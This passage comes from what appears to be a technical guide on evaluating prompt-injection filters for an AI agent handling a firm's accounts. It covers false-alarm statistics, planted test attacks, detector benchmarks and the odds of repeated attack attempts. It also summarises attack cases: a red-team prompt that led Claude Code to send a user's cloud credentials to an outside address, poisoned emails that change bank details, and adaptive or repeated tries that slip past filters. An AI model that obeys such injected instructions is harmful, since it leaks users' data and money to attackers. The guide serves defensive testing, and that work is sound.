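| 20 | 33% | 18% | 2% |
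| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |

Errors are rarely independent. If the filter tends to misclassify one supplier's invoices because of their layout, a task that involves ten of them may produce ten false alarms while other tasks produce none. The false alarms in Liu's replay were clustered in a similar way.

The operator can bound the chance of a false alarm in a task without assuming that errors on different inputs are independent. If each of the task's $k$ inputs has the same false-positive rate $f$, the chance is at least $f$ and at most $kf$. For 20 inputs at 0.1%, it lies between 0.1% and 2%. The upper limit is safer for planning, and for small rates it is close to the result under independence. The operator can later get the true figure from the log by counting the harmless tasks that had at least one flag.

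*Implementing AI Guardrails*, Bhavsar's guide for the software company Splunk, advises keeping the cumulative false-positive rate below 2%. In his example, a chain of five checks, each 90% accurate, blocks 41% of legitimate traffic. That figure ($1-0.9^5$) assumes that each check independently blocks 10% of harmless requests.

For an agent, the effect of Bhavsar's advice depends on whether the 2% applies to each input or to the whole task. If each input has a 2% chance of a false alarm after all the checks, about a third of 20-input tasks will be interrupted. If the 2% applies to a whole 20-input task, each input can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.1%, and if five checks screen every input, each check can have a rate of only about 0.02%. Bhavsar offers no evidence for choosing 2%, but it seems a reasonable target for whole tasks, though it is far too high for single inputs.

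### What happens when filters are stacked

Operators often combine filters and flag an input if any of them does. This catches more attacks, but each filter adds false alarms. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, measured the effect on 1,000 emails from the Enron collection, a public archive of real business mail. They tested the filters at the settings used in their earlier competition to attack a simulated email assistant.

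| Filter | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with the Phi-3 model | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with the Phi-4 model | 5.7% |
| Language model judge | 5.0% |
| Any of the four | 10.0% |

TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads an email to detect whether the email has changed the model's task. If the four filters had made independent errors, they would have flagged about 14% of the emails between them. They actually flagged 10%, which means that some emails set off more than one filter.

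Abdelnabi and colleagues say that a 10% false alarm rate would be too high for a deployed system without further calibration. It would be especially bad for an agent because, if errors are independent, a task that involved reading 20 such emails would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

Stacking can also remove false alarms. In the legal-contract study, the second model did this by checking only what the first had flagged. The operator should check which arrangement a product uses, because a vendor could describe either as a layered defence. If any layer can block, the operator has to measure the false-positive rate of the whole stack.

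### How many harmless inputs are enough?

A clean trial can mean that the filter is good or that the trial was short. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless inputs is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives a 95% upper bound:

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a filter flags none of n harmless inputs, the operator can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 3/n, because a filter with a higher rate would have raised at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. To show that the rate is under 0.1%, the operator therefore needs about 3,000 harmless inputs with no flags. The text classifier flagged none of 1,000 Enron emails, which supports only an upper bound of about 0.3%.

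If the filter does raise some false alarms, the operator needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| False alarms seen | 95% upper bound | Harmless inputs needed to show a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | About 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | About 17,000 |

The operator should choose the sample size before starting. Someone who checks the count every day and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop when the good result is due to chance.

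A quiet channel with 40 harmless inputs a week would take about 75 weeks to supply 3,000. Two weeks without a false alarm would leave an upper bound of 3.7% on its false alarm rate. The operator can add old messages from the same channel in an offline test, accept a looser bound, or keep a person reviewing that channel's flags.

A threshold that meets a false-positive target on a small sample can miss it on other queries. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads a model's internal activity for signs that a request breaks the agent's rules, such as a request for travel advice sent to a cooking assistant. The researchers chose a threshold that flagged at most 1% of 100 harmless queries, then measured the false-positive rate on the remaining harmless queries. For the cooking assistant, the rate was 0.85%, 2.68% and 0.34% with three different models. For two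 agents with more detailed rules, it was 1.34% and 3.67%.

Three of the five rates were above the 1% target, which isn't surprising with only 100 calibration queries. At most one of those queries could exceed the threshold, so the lowest threshold that met the target was the second-highest score. A new query has a 2 in 101 chance, or about 2%, of scoring higher than that, and the five measured rates averaged 1.8%. With an unlucky calibration sample, the true rate could be as high as about 4.7%. A sample of 100 queries is too small to establish that a threshold has a 1% false-positive rate, let alone 0.1%, though this doesn't mean that PVDetector is a poor filter.

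The bound also applies only to text like the sample. In a separate test, Abdelnabi and colleagues' judge flagged none of their harmless synthetic emails but 5% of the Enron emails, which were longer and contained forwarded threads, signatures, and everyday requests to send or forward things. Testing more synthetic emails would have tightened the bound without showing how often the judge flags real email.

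Results for ProtectAI's classifier vary even more. It flagged none of the harmless cooking queries in Wang and colleagues' tests. In Shire and Kim's tests, it flagged 8.3% of the public security-related prompts and 41% of the harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. The two teams may have used different versions, but the different kinds of text they tested more likely explain most of the gap.

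Repeated text causes a similar problem. If the invoicing system sends 3,000 notifications from one template, with only the names and amounts changed, the operator has tested something closer to one text than 3,000. Attacks also repeat. In the web survey, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections. Before applying the formula, the operator should group near-identical texts and count the groups.

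### A monitoring run of 200,000 inputs

Suppose the accounts desk's filter has screened 200,000 inputs over three months, including chat messages and every result from the agent's tools. It flagged 400, and reviewers judged 370 of them harmless and 30 to be attacks. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Precision is 30 out of 400, or 7.5%. The false-positive rate is 370 divided by the number of harmless inputs, which the operator doesn't know exactly because the filter may have missed some attacks. If it missed none, the rate is 370 out of 199,970, or 0.185%, and if it missed 100, the rate still rounds to 0.185%. Reviewers therefore need to label only the flags to measure false alarms, although measuring the detection rate takes more work.

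The sample is large enough to put the false-positive rate between 0.17% and 0.20% with 95% confidence. Precision is less certain, at between 5% and 11%, because it depends on only 30 attacks. For a task with 20 inputs, the average rate implies about a 3.6% chance of a false alarm, so the filter narrowly misses the 2% target.

The picture changes when the operator splits the log by trust level and channel:

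| Trust level and channel | Inputs | Flags | Harmless flags | Attacks flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved colleague, staff chat | 60,000 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.02% |
| Known customer, invoicing notifications | 80,000 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Known customer, email | 50,000 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 0.20% |
| Stranger, email sent directly | 8,000 | 60 | 32 | 28 | 0.40% |
| Stranger, email forwarded by staff | 2,000 | 220 | 220 | 0 | 11% |
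| Total | 200,000 | 400 | 370 | 30 | 0.19% |

Forwarded email makes up 1% of the inputs but 59% of the false alarms. Splitting the inputs by trust level alone would have shown part of the problem, since the two stranger rows have a combined rate of 2.5%. But it would also have made direct email from strangers look much worse than it is, because nearly half of the flags on direct email from strangers are real attacks.

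Reading the forwarded messages might explain the false alarms. The bookkeeper writes "please deal with this" above a customer's email, so the filter receives an instruction followed by quoted text, as in many injections. The software could separate her line from the forwarded text before scoring either, as the trust rules already require.

Without the forwarded messages, the remaining traffic would have a false-positive rate of 0.08% and a precision of 17% at the same threshold. Raising the threshold for everyone, the obvious response to seeing only the total, would let through more of the attacks in strangers' direct email, where 28 of the 30 confirmed attacks arrived.

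Real filters show the same unevenness. Shire and Kim tested a simple word-counting classifier on harmless text from four fields. It flagged 25.2% of the legal texts, 1.2% of the financial ones, 0.4% of the computer code and none of the medical texts. The average, 6.7%, is not close to the rate for any of the four fields. A law firm that relied on it would expect about a quarter of the false alarms it would get.

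Splitting the log too finely creates its own errors, because each group has fewer inputs. A channel with 200 harmless inputs and no flags could still have a false-positive rate of 1.5%. If the operator calculates a 95% bound for each of twenty groups, about one of those bounds may be wrong by chance. It makes sense to choose the groups in advance, using the trust levels and channels that will later have their own blocking settings.

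### Labelling the flags

These calculations depend on someone deciding correctly which flags were attacks. This requires knowledge of both the firm's business and prompt injection. The bookkeeper knows that a certain supplier asks for copies of invoices every quarter, while a security specialist is more likely to notice a planted line addressed to an AI assistant. Ideally, both label each flag without seeing the filter's score or the other's answer. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.99 may be inclined to find an attack.

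Measuring false alarms first requires a written definition of an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* counted text as an injection if it works as an instruction to an automated model, but not if it only describes or quotes one. By that test, a website's note telling AI systems not to reuse its content is an injection. The survey confirmed 15,387 cases from Common Crawl and two other sources, and about 4,000 of them were attempts to protect data. Google treated some instructions to AI systems as benign, such as a request that summaries include relevant context. Two firms with identical mail and filters could report very different precision because they defined attacks differently.

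The accounts desk could define an attack as text that tries to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for and would object to. This definition would cover the supplier's planted instruction and exclude a customer's request to ignore her last message. It would also exclude a security newsletter that quotes a famous injection.

Labelling every flag twice takes time. At two minutes a flag, 400 flags would take two reviewers about 27 hours in total. The web survey had 31,206 matches to check and saved work in three ways:

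- The researchers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page, so that they could judge a whole group together.
- They accepted every match in a page's HTTP headers (technical information that the server sends with the page) as real, because such phrases have no normal use there.
- Two reviewers each took a separate part of the remaining matches. The team then cross-checked 200 entries from each reviewer, discussed disagreements, and jointly reviewed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

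Grouping works well for the notifications in a firm's log, but one wrong decision affects the whole group. The header rule accounted for at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections confirmed in Common Crawl, so a large part of the result depends on that one assumption. The assumption is plausible, but an operator who uses a similar shortcut should still read a random sample of the cases it covers.

Label errors matter most in an offline test, where the operator runs the filter over text that is supposed to be harmless. If a share $e$ of that text actually consists of attacks, the filter will flag most of them correctly, and the operator will count those flags as false alarms. The measured rate will be

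$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)f + e\,d$$

If a filter flags 0.1% of harmless texts and catches 80% of attacks, but 0.5% of the texts labelled harmless are actually attacks, the measured false-positive rate will be 0.5%. Four-fifths of the apparent false alarms will be attacks that the filter caught. The share of wrong labels therefore has to be well below the rate the operator wants to measure. Even one mislabelled attack in 1,000 texts would raise the measured rate from 0.1% to nearly 0.2%.

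Shire and Kim checked the labels in their difficult harmless set by having two people classify 200 of the texts. The second person didn't know the first one's answers or any filter's output. They agreed on whether 199 of the texts were harmless, and the researchers estimated the label error at 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.8%. The true error may be higher, because two people can make the same mistake. The first reviewer considered three texts not clearly harmless, which would suggest an error of 1.5%. Both estimates are small compared with a measured false-positive rate of 31%, but too large for these labels to support a claim of 0.1%.

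In a monitoring run, label errors affect precision much more than they affect the false-positive rate. If reviewers wrongly marked eight of the 370 harmless flags as attacks, precision would rise from 7.5% to 9.5%, while the false-positive rate would fall only from 0.185% to 0.181%. A filter's supporters could make it look considerably better by labelling a few doubtful flags as attacks, so the people who chose the filter shouldn't be the only ones labelling its flags.

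A language model can help sort the flags, but its labels need checking. Abdelnabi and colleagues manually reviewed 200 of the labels a model had given their competition entries and found 198 correct. That 1% error rate is low enough for deciding which flags people should read first, but too high for certifying a set of harmless emails that will be used to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The sorting model should also be different from any model used in the filter, since a model that has mislabeled a harmless email as an attack once is likely to do so again.

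Some cases will remain doubtful after discussion. A supplier might ask "your assistant" to send all future statements to a new address, and nobody can tell whether this means the software or a junior clerk. The reviewers should keep such cases in a separate category, and the operator can calculate the results twice, counting them first as harmless and then as attacks. If ten of the 370 flags judged harmless were doubtful, precision would be between 7.5% and 10%. A phone call to the supplier might settle a case, and the operator should log the answer with the date and the caller's name.

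## Measuring missed attacks

Reviewers could find every false alarm in the invented run of 200,000 inputs by checking the 400 that the filter flagged. Any attacks it missed are among the 199,600 inputs it passed, and the log alone doesn't show whether there are none or hundreds.

### What unflagged traffic can show

Suppose the reviewers read 3,000 unflagged inputs, chosen at random, and find no attacks. The bound used for false alarms applies here too, so up to 0.1% of the unflagged inputs could still be attacks. That is about 200, while the filter found 30. At worst, its detection rate is

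$$\frac{30}{30+200} \approx 13\%$$

and at best it is 100%. Three thousand clean inputs have barely narrowed the range.

Reading more unflagged inputs improves the estimate only slowly. To show that the filter catches at least 80% of attacks, the reviewers would have to rule out eight or more misses, which means reading about 62,000 unflagged inputs without finding an attack. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 500 hours.

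Reading unflagged inputs from the channels where attacks are likely works much better. In the invented run, 28 of the 30 confirmed attacks arrived in email that strangers sent directly, and only 7,940 inputs on that channel went unflagged. If the reviewers take all 3,000 inputs from that channel and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that the filter missed no more than six there. The detection rate on that channel would then be at least 28 out of 34, or 82%. This result is useful, but it doesn't cover the other channels, and it assumes that a tired reviewer would recognise an attack that the filter missed.

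The agent's later actions can reveal some missed attacks, but not reliably. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. At the accounts desk, a payment reminder with the wrong bank details would look like any other reminder.

Even a perfect count of last quarter's missed attacks would reflect only the people who attacked that quarter. For these reasons, the operator needs evidence from outside live traffic.

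| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged inputs | An upper limit on missed attacks | A precise detection rate, when attacks are rare |
| Planted test attacks | The detection rate for chosen kinds of attack on each channel | Performance against attacks nobody thought to plant |
| Red-team exercise | A route that the operator had overlooked | How often real attackers would find it |
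| Public test set | How filters compare on the same material | How they compare on the firm's own tool results |
| Past incidents | Whether a known attack would still get through | Anything about attacks nobody noticed |

### Planted attacks

A planted attack is a test injection that the operator sends through a real channel. Someone emails it to the inbox from an outside account, or types it into the customer free-text field in the invoicing system. The text passes through the same tools and formatting as a real attack, so the test also catches faults such as a channel that nobody connected to the filter.

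The planted instruction should call for a harmless, visible action, such as adding an agreed word to a reply. Each instruction also needs a unique marker so that the operator can later find every copy, including any in the agent's memory, and exclude them from the attack counts. Test attacks can easily reach agents by accident. Anthropic staff were discussing a working one on Slack when somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

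Suppose the accounts desk plants 60 different attacks on each of four channels. (These results are invented.)

| Channel | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent directly | 54 of 60 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Email forwarded by staff | 51 of 60 | 85% | 73% to 93% |
| Web pages | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 81% |
| Invoicing notifications | 21 of 60 | 35% | 23% to 48% |

The filter detected 70% of the planted attacks overall, but few of those in invoicing notifications. In the monitoring run, these notifications had looked like the safest traffic, with 80,000 inputs, eight false alarms and no attacks found. The planted attacks suggest that the filter may have found none because it misses most attacks in that channel.

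Sixty attacks is a convenient number because a filter that catches all of 59 independent attacks has a detection rate above 95%, with 95% confidence. Near-identical attacks count as one, as with templated notifications, so the set should vary in wording, length, language, position in the text and, most importantly, what the attack asks the agent to do.

Searching tool results for the exact text of a planted attack can miss some attacks. Liu first labelled results this way, but the simulated tools had rewrapped long lines, so every result carrying one type of attack was labelled harmless. Liu then ran each tool call twice, with and without the attack in the data, and marked a result as injected if the two results differed. An operator with a staging copy of the agent can do the same.

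### Red teams and past incidents

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and choose their own methods. In one such exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt, which the colleague ran in Claude Code. The prompt looked routine but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences depend on the user's intent, and here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

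No number of planted emails would have exposed that route. The success rate of 24 out of 25 is for one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often the agent fails in general. The useful result of a red-team exercise is a list of routes, each of which needs a fix or a control other than the filter.

Past incidents make good regression tests (tests that check whether something that used to work still does). *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* (Mola, Guo and Potts) describes how Datadog built a labelled set from simulated attacks, red-team scenarios and anonymised traffic from its own agents. Engineers test each change to the filter on this set and add anomalies from live use. A filter's score on such a set tends to rise over time, partly because developers fix the failures they can see. The operator should therefore keep some attacks that the developers never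 see.

### Fifteen detectors on agent tool results

Public test sets cost the least to use, and vendors quote them most. Liu's study, from October 2026, asked whether a detector's score on one set predicts how it will do inside an agent. It covered fifteen detectors and two language model judges on three collections:

- AgentDojo supplied 585 harmless tool results and 432 with injections, built from three attack templates. Another 720 injected results used five other templates.
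- τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It supplied 1,533 harmless results. Liu made 584 injected ones by adding attacks to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.
- BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers with inserted attacks. It supplied 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 injected ones.

The first three columns of figures below show the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives on the same collection. The last two show the share of harmless tasks flagged at least once at the detector's default threshold.

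| Detector | AgentDojo attacks | τ-bench attacks | BIPIA attacks | AgentDojo tasks flagged | τ-bench tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
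| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |

A buyer who chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent collections. For false positives, τ between the two agent collections was 0.67. A public test can therefore help an operator predict which filters will raise too many false alarms on tool results, but it helps much less in predicting which ones will catch attacks.

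The share of attacks a detector catches depends heavily on its threshold. At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections and flagged 20.0% of the harmless results in the same set. When Liu raised the threshold to bring false positives down to 1%, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 73.1% figure to a customer who could not use the default setting because it flags too many harmless results.

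Training data explains much of the pattern. Liu searched PIGuard's published training set and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its harmless emails. The 95.1% comes from the test half alone, and none of that half's attacks appeared in the training set. But PIGuard had been trained on the same kinds of email, with attacks from the same source.

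PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool results that contained one of those 53 and 55.8% of the results that contained one of the nine it had never seen, so training on an attack didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Nine is a small number, but the other AgentDojo templates support the same conclusion, since the leading detectors caught slightly more of those attacks than of the original three. Detection fell sharply when the format and setting changed, which is a strong reason to test on the firm's own tool results.

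Horizon-Labs had the best scores on both agent collections. Liu found no overlap between these collections and the filter's public training sources, but the search could find only exact copies. The training data did include attacks of the same form, with instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Wolf Defender's AgentDojo score deserves less confidence because its developers had evaluated it on material derived from AgentDojo and haven't published its training data.

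Detection rates also depend on the attack's goal. BIPIA includes attacks with instructions unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard caught 93% of those, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. One of the judges caught 69% of one kind of code attack but only 1% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's question. Its prompt was about unwanted actions, and Liu didn't try other wordings.

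All these detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get in real use. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts used to report the result, while an operator has to choose it in advance. The 1% threshold depends on only five or six of the 585 harmless AgentDojo results, and the 95% interval for one judge's detection rate ran from 27% to 75%. The tool results were also simulated. Liu used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, and has released the scripts so that others can check the numbers.

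The attacks also came from fixed templates. Attackers who adapt to a particular system succeed far more often than fixed test sets suggest. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacks written for one model (now an old one) raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

### When the ranking depends on the limit

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published in May 2026, reached a similar conclusion with chat prompts. It trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts and tested them on three unfamiliar collections. The hardest one paired 339 injections with 339 harmless prompts that used attack-like words. Two of the detectors changed places there as the false-positive limit rose:

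| False-positive limit | Word-frequency classifier | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% caught | 35% caught |
| 5% | 54% caught | 60% caught |
| 10% | 75% caught | 64% caught |

The word-frequency classifier is a simple statistical model that almost entirely ignores word order, while DeBERTa is a neural language model. The simple classifier scored higher on a standard accuracy measure that weighs attacks and harmless prompts equally. But DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so a firm that can tolerate no more than that would have chosen the wrong classifier by accuracy alone. DeBERTa's results varied widely across the study's three training runs, so the exact false positive rate at which the ranking changes isn't reliable.

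Results for LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf product that uses the ProtectAI v2 classifier from Liu's table, also depended on the test. On the hardest collection, it caught none of the injections at a 1% limit and 0.3% at a 5% limit. On a larger collection of conventional injections, it caught 33% at the 5% limit, more than any detector the researchers trained.

These absolute rates are weak evidence of how a commercial filter would perform, because the training set had only 694 prompts and none of the texts were tool results. But since the ranking changes with the false-positive rate, the operator should first use the monitoring log to set an acceptable rate, and only then compare filters at that rate.

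### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker who can send many emails is likely to get at least one past a filter that misses only 5% of attacks. As with false alarms in a task, if the miss rate is $m$ and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attacks gets past the filter is $1-(1-m)^k$. With $m$ at 5%, this chance passes one half at the 14th try and reaches 92% at the 50th. Cutting $m$ to 1% moves the halfway point only to 69 tries, which a script can make in an afternoon.

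An attacker's tries are rarely independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending an exact copy gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. An attack that gets past the filter still succeeds only if the model obeys it.

Repeating attacks raises their success rate, but by less than it would if each attempt were independent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, a tenfold increase. Independent attempts would have given about 3%. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each against an older model, and average success rose from 57% to 80%, where independent attempts would have given nearly 100%. Some attacks almost always work and others almost never do, so repeating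 the same ones adds less than the formula suggests. The choice of model also matters, as attacks on the most resistant model from another developer succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

The operator can limit the number of tries. Suppose the filter holds every later message from a sender after $r$ flags, until a person has looked. An attack then gets through only if the filter misses one before it has caught $r$ of them, and the chance of that is

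$$1-(1-m)^r$$

however many messages the attacker planned to send. With a 5% miss rate, holding after the first flag keeps the chance at 5%. Waiting for a third flag raises it to 14%.

Holding after one flag is reasonable for strangers, but it would cause trouble for known customers. At the 0.2% false-positive rate in the monitoring run, a customer who sends 100 emails a year has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each year. Two or three flags in a short period would be a better trigger for these customers.

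An attacker can get around this rule by opening new email accounts. The operator therefore also needs a limit on all first-time senders together, such as a cap on how many of their messages the agent handles per hour, and an alert when several unfamiliar addresses send similar flagged text. A rate limit doesn't stop a patient attacker, but it gives the reviewers time to see the flags before the fourteenth try.

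### Is 95% a failing grade?

The best-known objection to these filters comes from Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that vendors of such products often claim to catch 95% of attacks, but that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". The accounts-desk agent has all three features that he advises users never to combine in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

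In a separate note on the same day, Willison (2025) rejected the usual answer that no security measure is perfect. His example was SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, stop the attack completely when programmers apply them correctly. Fixing a mistake in a query restores full protection, but no equivalent repair exists for a filter that misses 5% of attacks.

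The comparison is fair as a standard, but no one has such a fix for an agent that reads free text and decides for itself what to do. Some designs give up part of that freedom. Willison describes one in which the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside text, so a hostile email might corrupt the wording of a reply but couldn't change who receives it. This design wouldn't suit a task where the agent has to read an email to find out whom to contact.

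Tests support using a filter as one layer of defense for agents that keep that freedom. In tests of browser use, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards cut the success rate by more than four-fifths, while the older ones barely changed it. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and 1.4% is still too high for an agent that can move money.

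More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Willison (2026) reported on a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. However, the assistant's prompt contained explicit rules against revealing the secret, and the challenge tested only one secret and one kind of harm, so the result doesn't show that the accounts desk would resist a false change of bank details.

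Willison's objection is right about an agent protected only by a filter, because repeated attempts make a miss more likely. It is weaker when tool limits and approvals back up the filter. Much of the hostile text on the web is copied from a few templates and aimed at no particular victim, and removing 95% of it is useful. The operator should still plan for the filter to eventually miss an attack by someone who targets this firm and can keep trying.

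### What a detection gate can require

A promotion gate is a written condition that the filter must meet before it moves to a stricter stage. The gate for detection can be less demanding than the one for false alarms. Blocking with a filter that catches only 40% of attacks still stops more attacks than monitoring does. The main drawback is that the filter stops fewer attacks for the same number of false alarms. In the earlier break-even calculation, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 40% doubles the loss that would justify blocking, from $6,250 to $12,500.

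For each channel that will start blocking, a reasonable gate would require:

- at least 60 distinct planted attacks, with several different goals, in the format that the channel really delivers;
- a detection rate measured at the threshold the firm will use for blocking, with the lower end of its 95% interval above a minimum set beforehand;
- a result for every past incident, with an explanation for each miss;
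- a control other than the filter for each route that a red team found;
- a limit on repeated tries.

No study establishes what the minimum should be, but the firm can work one out from its own break-even calculation. The invoicing notifications, at 35%, might reasonably stay in monitoring mode while someone finds out why the filter does so badly on them.

The wording of the result matters because other people will rely on it. The evidence supports the statement "The filter caught 57 of 60 planted attacks in direct email on 3 October, at a threshold of 0.80", with a 95% interval of 86% to 99% for the detection rate on attacks of those kinds. It doesn't support the broader claim that "the filter stops 95% of attacks", because nobody has sampled future attacks. Passing the test also doesn't justify giving the agent a more dangerous tool or removing an approval step, because tool restrictions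 and approval steps exist for the attacks that the filter misses.

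## Turning on blocking, one trust level at a time

The monitoring log and the planted attacks show how often the filter makes each kind of mistake on each channel. To decide what the filter should block, the operator also needs to know how much harm those mistakes would do.

### When a block pays for itself

Suppose an input has probability $p$ of being an attack. Let $c$ be the cost of blocking a harmless input and $M$ the average cost of letting an attack through. $M$ is smaller than the loss from a successful attack, because the model ignores many of the attacks it reads. (In the earlier break-even calculation, it was $sH$.) Blocking costs $(1-p)c$ on average and passing the input on costs $pM$, so blocking is cheaper when

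$$p > \frac{c}{c+M}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any decision with two kinds of error. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the firm should block even an email that is 98% likely to be harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The loss from approving a fraud is the size of the payment, so the threshold falls as the payment grows. Similarly, an email that could change a supplier's bank details should have a lower threshold than one that could only affect a summary.

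Base rates differ between trust levels, so it helps to separate them from the filter's evidence. The likelihood ratio $L$ is how many times more often attacks produce a given result from the filter than harmless inputs do. With base rate $b$, the rule becomes

$$L > \frac{c}{M} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

The figures below are illustrative.

| Channel | Attack rate | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Evidence needed to block |
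|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's channel | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 1,000 to 1 |
| Public channel | 1 in 100 | 100 | About 1 to 1 |
| Public channel without dangerous tools | 1 in 100 | 10 | About 10 to 1 |

At 1 to 1, the filter adds nothing to the decision, because blocking every message on the public channel would do about as much harm as letting every message through. An operator who gets this result should remove tools from the channel before adjusting the threshold. If a miss is only ten times as harmful as a false block, blocking anyone requires real evidence.

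The ratio $d/f$ is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which measures how strongly the flag indicates an attack. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo tool results, at a 1% false-positive rate, this ratio was about 82 to 1 for Horizon-Labs and about 2 to 1 for PIGuard. ProtectAI v2 caught only 0.5% of the attacks at that rate, so a flag from it was evidence against an attack. All of these ratios are far below the 1,000 to 1 that the owner's channel needs. To show that a filter reaches that level while catching 80% of attacks, the operator would need to run about 3,750 harmless inputs through it without a single flag.

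### Why a score of 0.91 isn't a 91% chance

The supplier's email scored 0.91, but the operator can't use that score as $p$ in the formula, because a filter's score is a probability only after calibration. Calibration means adjusting the scores until, for example, about 30% of the inputs that score 0.30 are attacks. Many classifiers also default to a threshold of 0.5, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as most likely not optimal for a given task.

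Even a well-calibrated score is correct only for one base rate. Elkan shows how to convert a probability $p$ from base rate $b$ to a new base rate $b'$. In terms of odds, the conversion is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

If a score of 0.91 was the correct probability of an attack on a test set that was half attacks, the same text has about a 4% chance of being an attack on a channel where 1 input in 250 is an attack. On a channel with 1 attack in 100,000 inputs, the chance is about 0.01%. With a blocking threshold of 1%, the filter should block the text on the first channel and let it through on the second.

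This conversion assumes that the two channels differ only in their base rate. Their false-positive rates also differed widely in the monitoring run, so the operator has to measure the strength of the filter's evidence separately on each channel.

Scores can also be badly wrong about new kinds of attack. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released classifiers on one collection of simple prompts, then kept those thresholds for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks the classifiers missed ranged from 1% to 97%. They gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of no more than about 0.01, so a low score did not mean that a text was safe.

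Overall calibration error, the usual summary, can hide this problem. In one of Biswas's tests, with 60 attacks and 778 harmless texts, a version of Prompt Guard 2 had an overall error of only 0.06 but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone. The harmless texts dominated the average, and they would dominate it even more in real traffic. A vendor's calibration figures are useful only if they include a separate figure for attacks.

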